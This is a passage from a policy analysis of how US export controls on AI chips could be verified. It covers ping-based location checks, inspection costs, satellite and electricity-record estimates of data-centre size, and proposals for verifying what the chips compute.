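Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms). The signal has to go out and come back, so

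maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

A reply after 10 ms therefore puts the chip within

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is usually much closer than this limit, since cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. A conservative estimate would use the speed of light in air, about 300 km per ms, because some links are by radio. The limit would then be 1,500 km.

The time the chip spends signing adds to the measured delay, which raises the limit on how far away the chip could be. If signing takes 5 ms and the server doesn't subtract it, the limit grows by 500 km. The server can subtract the signing time only if the chip is known to be unable to sign any faster.

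A chip's owner can delay its reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is weak evidence of anything, since the network may be congested. The table shows what could be inferred from reply times measured at a server in Abu Dhabi, based on the speed of light in fibre. The nearest point on China's border is about 2,400 km from Abu Dhabi, and mainland Iran is a little over 200 km away.

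| Round trip | Greatest distance | Ruled out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | China and mainland Iran | Much of the UAE and nearby parts of Oman |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | China | Southern Iran, Qatar, much of Saudi Arabia |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Most of China | The western edge of China |

A 10 ms reply is enough to show that a chip meant for Abu Dhabi has not gone to Shanghai, but not that it has stayed out of Iran, which is also under a US arms embargo.

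Several servers in different places can narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. In tests of such methods, the median error has been below 100 km. That is usually enough to identify a country, but it is too imprecise to identify an address. If BIS approves a particular building, a ping cannot show that the chips are still there rather than in another data centre across town. If G42 disperses its campus around the UAE, a ping might not show which of two neighbouring sites a rack is in.

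### What Nvidia already offers

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor how their chips perform at different data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Because the tool is designed to help owners manage their own chips, a smuggler has no reason to use it honestly.

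The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said the company's technical staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about Foster's account.

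Engineers have also demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s (Dorsey, 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*), so the basic method works on an existing chip. The demonstration gives less evidence about how many false alarms the method would produce in a network of hundreds of thousands of chips, or how well it would withstand an owner trying to defeat it.

### CSET's comparison of methods

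The most thorough comparison of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for CSET in 2026. It covers five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. The table has seven rows because it lists the three main types of geolocation separately.

| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
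|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits and examines the chips | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps track of the owner's chips | No |
| Geolocation by GPS | The chip's position comes from satellite signals | No |
| Geolocation by network topology | The networks a chip connects to suggest its position | No |
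| Geolocation by ping | The reply time limits the chip's distance | Yes |

CSET judged each method on whether BIS could confirm the answer (verifiability), whether the answer was close to the truth (accuracy), whether a dishonest owner could easily fake it (security), and whether BIS could ask again later (repeatability). Every method that failed did so on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

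Security is the hardest test because the owner holds the camera in a video inspection, chooses what goes into the parcel in a mail-in inspection, and runs the computer that hosts the inventory software. Fleet Intelligence is probably this kind of software. GPS receivers work poorly inside a data hall, and someone can fake the satellite signals.

CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. The Act's third option, a company's certificate, is not one of the five categories. It may be reasonable to trust an American cloud provider's signature, but the provider still needs a way to find out where its chips are.

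Feldgoise and his colleagues then compared the two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. In each scenario, they modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings did in any scenario.

The ten million scenarios are based on assumptions about costs, smuggling and how often each method works, because nobody has run a national system of chip pings. A result that holds in every scenario does not depend on any single choice among those assumptions. It could still be wrong if all the scenarios shared a mistake, such as underestimating how often smugglers would defeat the pings.

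In the study, Feldgoise says pings have serious limitations, and he wants physical inspections to supplement them, especially to follow up leads. He expects part of the benefit to come from smugglers having to spend money on getting round the checks, but he thinks nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter.

### What inspections cost

Avellar's report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) covers much of the same ground but focuses on measures the government could have running in about a year. She suggests on-site visits, video walkthroughs and delay checks to verify where the chips are.

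Avellar and CSET disagree most about video. CSET rules it out as insecure. Avellar also warns that an owner could stage a walkthrough or fake the footage with AI, but she keeps video as a cheaper step before a visit. Her plan starts with delay checks on all the chips, and uses video or an inspector only when something looks wrong. That seems sensible, because an auditor who directs the camera live and picks the racks can clear up an innocent discrepancy in an hour. But BIS should not close a serious case on video evidence alone.

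Neither the CSET interview nor Avellar's summary gives a price per visit, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose two inspectors spend a week on a site visit, including travel, and the visit costs $20,000. In that time they could examine about 300 chips, which would probably reveal a 1% shortfall at a site of almost any size.

| | One campus with 500,000 chips | 500 sites with 1,000 chips each |
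|---|---|---|
| Visits | 1 | 500 |
| Cost | $20,000 | $10 million |
| Cost per chip at the site | 4 cents | $20 |
| Inspectors' time | 2 weeks | 1,000 weeks |

At a large campus, the visit costs almost nothing per chip, and even $20 is small compared with a chip's price of tens of thousands of dollars. But there are too few inspectors. 1,000 weeks of work would occupy about 22 inspectors full time, roughly twice the number of export control officers BIS has abroad.

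Video inspections reduce travel more than labour. Examining 300 chips takes an auditor as long by video as in person, and a technician at the site has to hold the camera throughout.

Mail-in inspection works least well for large sites. A random sample of 300 chips would come from almost 300 different trays. If the operator had to remove each four-chip tray, about 1,200 chips would be out of service until technicians had replaced or returned them. The sampled chips would also spend days in the post, where they are easier to steal than in a guarded hall.

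Avellar proposes using accredited private auditors. They would relieve the shortage of staff, and companies could pay for them. But if a data centre chose and paid its own auditor, it might pick the most lenient one. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning auditors itself and repeating some of their inspections, but it would first have to set up the accreditation system.

Inspectors also have to guard against staged visits. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), some buyers have diverted the real servers and passed audits with non-working replicas. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the Act's phrase "periodic on-site audits" because it does not require the audits to be unannounced. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the criticism is sound and applies equally to BIS's 2024 rules for approving whole sites.

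Signed replies would help here too, because a replica has no valid key and cannot answer a challenge. An inspector could ask for replies from all 72 chips in a rack, have a technician switch the rack off, and confirm that those 72 stopped answering. This would briefly interrupt a customer's work, but would show that the chips were in that rack without anyone taking it apart.

### Checking a campus of 500,000 chips

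The number of pings grows with the number of chips, but each one costs very little. A server that handled 100 replies a second would get through all of Stargate UAE in

500,000 ÷ 100 = 5,000 seconds

or about 83 minutes. The programming, the servers and the key records cost nearly the same for one site as for a thousand. A team of ten people counting racks would need about a month.

Following up the failures takes longer. If 0.1% of the chips failed each monthly check for innocent reasons, someone would have to explain 500 cases a month. Repeating the ping would clear many of them, but it would not help if a network fault had slowed a whole hall and made thousands of chips fail together.

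Chips that don't respond to location checks are a bigger problem while the campus is growing. If new racks wait a month for installation, their chips and those away for repair will make up nearly 9% of a 500,000-chip site. None of these chips can respond, so a theft of 5,000 would be hard to detect among them.

BIS could deal with much of this by setting deadlines. For instance, it could require every chip to respond within 60 days of delivery and compare the responses with the sellers' shipping lists. BIS would then learn of a diverted shipment after two months, possibly much sooner than through an operator's half-yearly reports. Chips under repair would need a similar deadline.

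The shipping lists matter as much as the pings, because a server cannot flag a missing reply from a chip it has no record of. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that BIS require companies to notify it of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. With those records, BIS would know which chips to expect in Abu Dhabi and whom to ask about a missing one.

An annual visit to a single campus would therefore add a lot at little cost. Pings would cover all the running chips between visits, so inspectors could concentrate on the storeroom, the repair records and the racks that had not responded. Relying on pings alone is easier to justify for hundreds of small data centres, where regular visits would take more inspectors than BIS has.

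### Objections and replies

Critics worry most about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the location feature could make chips less secure, both in the United States and in allied countries that depend on them. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises the same concern and argues that attaching the Act to the defence bill has inhibited debate.

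Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". But the sentence it quotes only rules out reading the Act as requiring anything that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a feature that disables a chip outside a permitted area), so a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily.

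The suspicion that location checks could lead to further controls has some basis. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow chips in restricted places, once other technology allowed it. A future Congress could try to add such controls to the location system, but it would need to pass another law or persuade the manufacturers.

The assurance about kill switches also doesn't cover accidental flaws. Software that answers messages from outside gives attackers another place to look for them. Avellar notes that delay checks can use "attestation", an existing feature by which a chip proves its identity, which limits how much new code the manufacturer has to write. The expert review in Huizenga's amendment would be a good time to look for flaws, if the department finished it before choosing a mechanism.

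Privacy is a smaller concern at a very large data centre. A ping reveals which chip answered and roughly how far away it is, but it need not expose the customer's data, and the location of a 10-square-mile campus is already known. However, regular replies from every chip would show how many were running and how quickly the operator was expanding. A company might consider that information commercially sensitive, and a buyer such as the UAE's armed forces would certainly consider it sensitive.

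Foreign buyers may also distrust a chip that reports to a server they don't control. Beijing has denounced the package of chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). China is the bills' target, but governments in the Gulf or Southeast Asia could have their own objections to American monitoring. CNAS describes the feature as a way for owners to prove that their chips are not in China, which might appeal to such buyers. G42 has itself proposed continuous location tracking, so at least one large foreign customer is prepared to accept it. Buyers may also prefer an automatic check to frequent visits from American officials or a refusal to sell.

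Chips in transit have no power, so they cannot respond to delay checks. Avellar counts this as a limitation because smugglers often divert chips before anyone has switched them on. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US officials hid tracking devices in some high-risk shipments. Chip companies can also have employees follow a consignment from the factory to its destination, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes as expensive and open to abuse. If chips had a deadline for their first reply, BIS would eventually learn that a shipment had gone missing, but by then the chips could be in China.

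A smuggler could also keep diverted chips permanently offline, where they would still be useful for some work. BIS would have only their serial numbers, their last known buyer and the fact that they had stopped responding, though that is more than it usually has now. A legitimate operator may also have reason to isolate its chips, for example at a military site, and inspectors would have to visit those sites instead.

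The objection that applies most directly to large data centres, made in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, is that a chip's location does not show who is using it. In the article's example, a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale. However, the Act does not require this, and checking a chip when it comes online and at intervals afterwards is much easier.

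Neither pings nor rack counts show who is using the chips. Every chip that Apex ordered from Megaspeed could pass both checks if it was running in the right data centre.

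## Observing data centres from outside

Anyone can buy a satellite image of a foreign data centre without asking its owner or its government, whereas rack counts, pings and customer lists require the operator to open the hall, connect the chips or hand over the records. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts keeps so much cooling and electrical equipment outdoors that an analyst can estimate its size from these images.

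Epoch AI, the research group behind the smuggling estimates, publishes a catalogue of AI data centres measured mainly in this way. In late November 2026 the catalogue listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads. The five largest are all in the United States and account for 28% of the IT power. The catalogue includes sites in Johor, Malaysia, where BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips.

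Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres opened in November 2025 with just over a dozen sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share at 46% for 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The catalogue mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and Epoch AI warns that the many data centres under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

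### Finding and recognising a site

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news story, a commercial database or social media. Sometimes these sources give only a rough location. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centres they noticed while looking for one of Meta's.

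From above, a data hall looks much like a warehouse, so analysts search for three kinds of equipment around it. Cooling units appear as rectangular boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside the building. A substation connects the site to the grid, and in the United States it looks like a grey slab covered in electrical gear. In China and the Gulf, operators often put the substation indoors, so an analyst used to American sites may miss it.

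Building permits provide details that images can't. American operators normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Many operators install enough backup power to run the whole site, so the total capacity suggests how much electricity the site can draw. Epoch AI warns that this method is becoming less reliable at the largest sites, where backup capacity can fall well short of peak demand. Applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned.

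Local governments in the United States often put these documents online, but practice varies widely elsewhere. An analyst therefore has less information about data centres in Abu Dhabi than about those in Texas.

### From cooling to power

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, which is why cooling equipment is the best visible clue to a site's power. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity varies with features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. It then calculates

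IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model put the total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, every three gallons a minute remove 4.396 kW of heat:

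144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW ≈ 212 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building at the site only 79 MW of IT power. Spare cooling towers could partly explain why this figure is lower. Cooling capacity is closer to a ceiling on IT power than a measurement of it, and Epoch AI needs other evidence to estimate how far below it a building's IT power is.

The specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Where it could check the model's estimates against another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure, and it expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same comparison data, so the model may be less accurate for sites outside that data.

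Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first treated the units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard buildings are even harder to assess because they have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings.

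### Working through Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a good test because there are several kinds of evidence about it. The campus has eight buildings, cooled by rows of rectangular chillers with 24 fans each. Epoch AI has six estimates of the total power of one building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Some of the estimates come from reports of the site's capacity and others from the cooling equipment or the chips.

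Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power at 103 MW per building, which is consistent with a PUE of about 1.4. For the campus, that makes

103 MW × 8 = 824 MW

The conversion to chips works as it did for Abu Dhabi. Nvidia's B200, the chip in the GB200 racks, draws about 1.2 kW, and Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and the network:

103,000 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 49,000 chips per building

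If each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, one building has the equivalent of roughly 125,000 H100s. Epoch AI's figures are 127,000 for the building and 1.02 million for the campus.

From the cooling estimate alone, which could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, Epoch AI could place the campus anywhere between about 590 and 1,150 MW. The six estimates, scaled to IT power, narrow the range to about 780 to 1,060 MW, or 370,000 to 510,000 chips. An outside observer could therefore still be wrong by tens of thousands of chips, even about one of the best-documented AI data centres in the world.

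In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, or exactly 103 MW each. Crusoe, the company that developed the site, had already reported the same figure, so the match shows that the companies' statements agree but is not a separate test of the cooling model.

Oracle's statement also shows how hard it is to tell from overhead images when a data centre starts operating. In late July, images showed the last four buildings with roofs on, but Epoch AI could not tell whether they were running and left its total at 412 MW. Six weeks later, Oracle said it had handed two of them over to its customer. A finished building looks much the same from above before and after the racks arrive, so Epoch AI uses indirect signs. In March, it had concluded that two other buildings were not fully running, partly because fewer cars were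 parked outside them than outside the two already in use.

The last two buildings at Abilene, which account for a quarter of the campus's listed computing power, are on the list only because of an extrapolation. In March, Building 8 looked roughly the same as Building 3 had in September 2025. Epoch AI reasoned that Building 3 took seven months to go from that stage to operation, so Building 8 should be ready by early November. But its timeline shows Building 3 starting up in late May, eight months after the September image. At that pace, Building 8 would not be ready until late November.

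### Sites in China and the Gulf

The same methods work where BIS is unlikely to get an inspection. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia and estimates its IT power at 170 MW. To tell which buildings were running, the researchers looked for coloured smears on the cooling fans. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan leaves a smear. The researchers also noted water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside.

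Huawei's campus has much less computing power for its electricity than the American sites:

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

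Images do not show which chips a data centre contains. An analyst who assumed that Horinger used Nvidia's latest chips, for example, would overestimate its computing power by about two and a half times. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from what the owner was buying at the time, allowing three months between sale and installation. This works for a company that buys openly, but smuggled chips would not appear in purchase records, so a Chinese site that held them could be much more powerful than it seemed.

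Analysts can also use satellite images to check an operator's announcements. Khazna, which is building the Abu Dhabi campus, began a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, another emirate, in 2024. It announced in October that it had broken ground, and a free satellite image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only around August, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

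Recent images could help exporters follow up BIS's red flag about sites whose operators cannot confirm they have the power and space for an order. An image would show, for example, that a building meant to hold 50,000 chips still has no roof. High-resolution images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. The Abu Dhabi campus covers about 26 square kilometres, so one image of all of it would cost around $400 at the lowest price and perhaps $8,000 at $300 per square kilometre. Either amount is small compared with the price of 50,000 chips, though weekly images of every large site would become expensive.

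There is little public evidence on Abu Dhabi itself. When Epoch AI updated its entry for Stargate UAE in November 2026, its only high-resolution image was a year old, and the entry lists the type of cooling as unknown. Epoch AI estimated from the progress at Ajman that the first 200 MW would be running by 1 December (Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*), but a week after that date engineers were only starting to commission the buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the whole gigawatt will supply 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. With GB200 racks at 2 kW per chip, the same gigawatt would supply 1.25 million. The estimate is higher because Epoch AI treats the gigawatt as IT power and apparently expects newer chips in the later buildings.

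### The size at which detection fails

The catalogue shows how well outsiders can measure sites they already know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a July study from the Existential Risk Observatory, examines how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it. The study was meant to inform treaties that would limit AI development, but smuggled chips raise the same question because a buyer has to install them somewhere.

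Koopmanschap and Barten started from Epoch AI's earlier data. The catalogue then covered sites with about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 15%. Sales records and company reports tied 15.7 million chips to an owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for. However, knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are, since a company with 200,000 chips may keep them in one building or in fifty.

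The figure grew from 15% to 46% in about a year, which suggests that it was low at first mostly because Epoch AI had not yet had time to study more sites. The remaining sites will probably be harder to study, because many are smaller.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size detection gets much worse, because the cooling equipment starts to look ordinary:

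| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Other places with similar equipment | Data centres of at least this power worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

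A 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A data centre with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

The 10 MW figure also comes from an experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

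Four sites are too few to locate the limit. A classifier that could find half of all small data centres would miss four in a row about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection might start to fail at 4 MW or at 9. A perfect detection rate also doesn't show how often a program mistakes other buildings for data centres. In a search of a million buildings, one false alarm per thousand would give investigators 1,000 buildings to check that aren't data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit relies on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

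The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful about searching from scratch, arguing that even the largest data centres can look too generic for an analyst to find without a prior location. Epoch AI's search in Mississippi succeeded, but the researchers already knew which county to search and what Amazon's buildings looked like. Outside observation seems to work best when a sales record, permit or rumour has narrowed the search.

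Satellite searches can reliably find data centres only down to about 10 MW, which is also BIS's threshold for closer scrutiny, so smaller sites can escape both. As chips improve, more computing power will fit in a site below 10 MW. If smugglers did take 660,000 H100-equivalents to China, buyers could have split them among 660 sites of 1,000 each, and a satellite search would probably miss nearly all of those sites.

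In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) recommend tracking chips rather than hoping to detect rogue data centres later. This is sound advice for small sites, but detecting a gigawatt campus is seldom a problem because its owner has usually announced it before construction begins.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that deliberate concealment makes data centres of any size harder to detect. They cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think sites near the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

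### What electricity records add

An electricity company can look for data centres in its customers' consumption. Most businesses use much more power during the day than at night, whereas AI chips tend to run around the clock. Engineers express the difference as a load factor:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a data centre running steadily comes close to 1. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) studied how well an investigator in the United States could use this difference to detect data centres. He considered sites as small as 16 H100s, which draw about 26 kW with cooling, the same as 20 households. He concludes that a utility could almost always identify such a site if the site had its own meter and the records were trustworthy.

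That is roughly 400 times smaller than the satellite limit. Koopmanschap and Barten are much less optimistic, because smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges also run continuously. Cryptocurrency mines are especially similar to AI data centres, and the US government has identified 137 mines with a combined capacity of over 10 GW. They think even a steady 10 MW load is not enough by itself to identify an AI data centre, and a 100 kW load looks like that of millions of medium-sized businesses.

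The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. Koopmanschap and Barten want the load to identify the site, while Parshall wants a list short enough for inspectors to visit. In a sample of 796 metered buildings with an average load above 50 kW, he found six with a typical monthly load factor over 0.9. If the same share applied to all 492,000 buildings of that size in a national model, inspectors would have

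6 ÷ 796 × 492,000 ≈ 3,700 buildings to visit

The model contains only about eight such buildings. The measured sample was not representative, so the true number is uncertain, and factories would add to it. A national government could make even 3,700 visits within its own country, but that is about twice the number of end-use checks BIS completes worldwide in a year.

Utilities already do similar work to find stolen electricity and hidden cannabis farms. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, since a large difference meant theft. It eventually cut theft by more than 80%. By Parshall's estimate, each illegal farm drew 20 to 40 kW, about as much as his smallest AI site. Malaysia's national utility detected 5,133 thefts through smart meters between 2021 and 2025, so the technical skills exist in at least one country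 where BIS worries about diversion.

Utilities save money by catching electricity thieves, but they have less reason to report a data centre that pays its bills, because it is a valuable customer. BIS cannot order a Malaysian or Emirati utility to hand over its records, and a Chinese one would almost certainly refuse. Privacy law may also restrict what utilities can share. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers with high consumption, and a civil-liberties group sued. Parshall notes that American courts protect the privacy of businesses less strictly than that of homes, but this doesn't help BIS abroad.

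A site that generates its own electricity also draws less from the grid, or nothing. Parshall leaves off-grid power out of his analysis, and Koopmanschap and Barten count it as a way to evade monitoring. But at very large sites the generators are often visible. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data centre. Photographs from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI started to remove the extra turbines, and an image from October showed 12.

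If a utility cooperates, its records show how much electricity a site uses. Satellite images can't show this, because a site could look the same in a quiet month as in a busy one. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. At Abilene, that would be about 490 to 660 MW of the site's 824 MW capacity.

### Large sites and their customers

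A bigger site is easier to find and measure from outside because it needs more land and cooling, takes longer to build, and generates more permits and press releases. For export control, the most useful result is a rough upper limit on the number of chips the site can run. Suppose sellers report shipping 100,000 GB200 chips to a data centre whose cooling can support 50 MW. At 2 kW each, the chips would need 200 MW, four times what the site could support. Even if the estimate were off by a factor of 1.4, BIS would have good reason to ask where the rest of the chips had gone.

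As in Abu Dhabi, power estimates are far too imprecise to reveal that 1% of the chips are missing. At Abilene those chips would draw about 8 MW, while Epoch AI's estimates for the campus span a range of nearly 300 MW.

Even at well-known sites, it can be unclear who owns the chips or who uses them. Cloud companies often keep such arrangements secret. Epoch AI describes G42 as the "likely" owner of the chips for Stargate UAE and calls Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site "speculative". At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so a list of owners alone would mislead readers about who benefits.

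Power estimates are even less useful for distinguishing customers. A Chinese customer at the threshold in BIS's November rule would use about 0.05% of the power at a site the size of Abilene. Large customers are no easier to identify. If the 440 systems that Apex ordered from Megaspeed were full racks of GB200s, they would draw about 53 MW. If they were all in one place, that would be enough to spot the data centre in satellite images, but not to tell whether the customer was Alibaba or a Singaporean company with no Chinese owner.

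## Verifying what the chips compute

BIS's November 2026 rule exempts recommender systems, but neither an inventory nor a satellite image would show whether a tenant was running one or training a language model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, sets out a detailed plan for finding out what chips compute. The plan is meant for treaties between rival states, but the paper also suggests that checks on how exported chips are used could replace some bans on selling to whole countries. The plan covers only "large-scale" computing, defined as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. BIS's threshold for Chinese customers, about 200 of the newest chips, is far lower.

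Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions:

- Did each declared job run as the operator described it?
- Did the job comply with the rules?
- Did the site's chips do any large job that the operator left out?
- Does the operator have other chips that it has not declared?

A violator would choose whichever check was easiest to evade, so the weakest check limits how well the system works. Location checks and satellite images help to find undeclared chips. The other three questions arise at known sites, such as the campus in Abu Dhabi.

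The plan has six "layers", each of which could in principle answer all four questions alone, so the others could still work if one failed. Baker and colleagues describe the work remaining on the layers, which varies greatly, but do not estimate how many years any layer would take to build.

### Features built into the chips

The first layer uses records produced by the chips themselves. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could record which code, model and data the chip used, and sign the record so that any alteration could be detected. By contrast, the signed replies used in location checks only identify the chip. A related feature, Confidential Computing, runs an agreed program on encrypted data, so an inspector could test a company's model without seeing it.

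This layer gives the clearest view of the work, but only if the operator cannot tamper with the chip or its software without leaving evidence. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted the technology with the AI company Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the current or next generation of AI chips is secure enough. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such security features. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing the 500,000 chips at Stargate UAE, at $30,000 each, would cost $15 billion, half the project's budget.

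Baker and colleagues worry that a chip's designer might secretly help the operator. BIS has an advantage here over the parties to a US-China treaty, because Nvidia is an American company under BIS's jurisdiction.

### Devices attached to the chips

Two further layers use separate equipment, which engineers could add to existing chips and design for security rather than speed.

A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and an inspector checks whether the sample fits the declared job. This works only if the data is unencrypted or the operator shares the keys. The volume of data is also a problem, because a link between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Links inside a server are at least ten times faster, and tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced and proprietary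 parts of the machine. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from the samples that a cluster ran only the declared job.

A related device is a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside each AI chip and checks its work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

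The other external layer is analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. An inspector uses these readings to estimate how much computation the site did, then compares the estimate with the total the operator declared. The inspector also reruns some of the declared work to check that it is genuine. To make the estimate, the inspector needs to know how efficiently each job should have run, which is difficult because a chip may use anything from under 1% to about 90% of its capacity. Standard electricity meters could measure a whole building, but measuring each chip precisely might require changes to the server.

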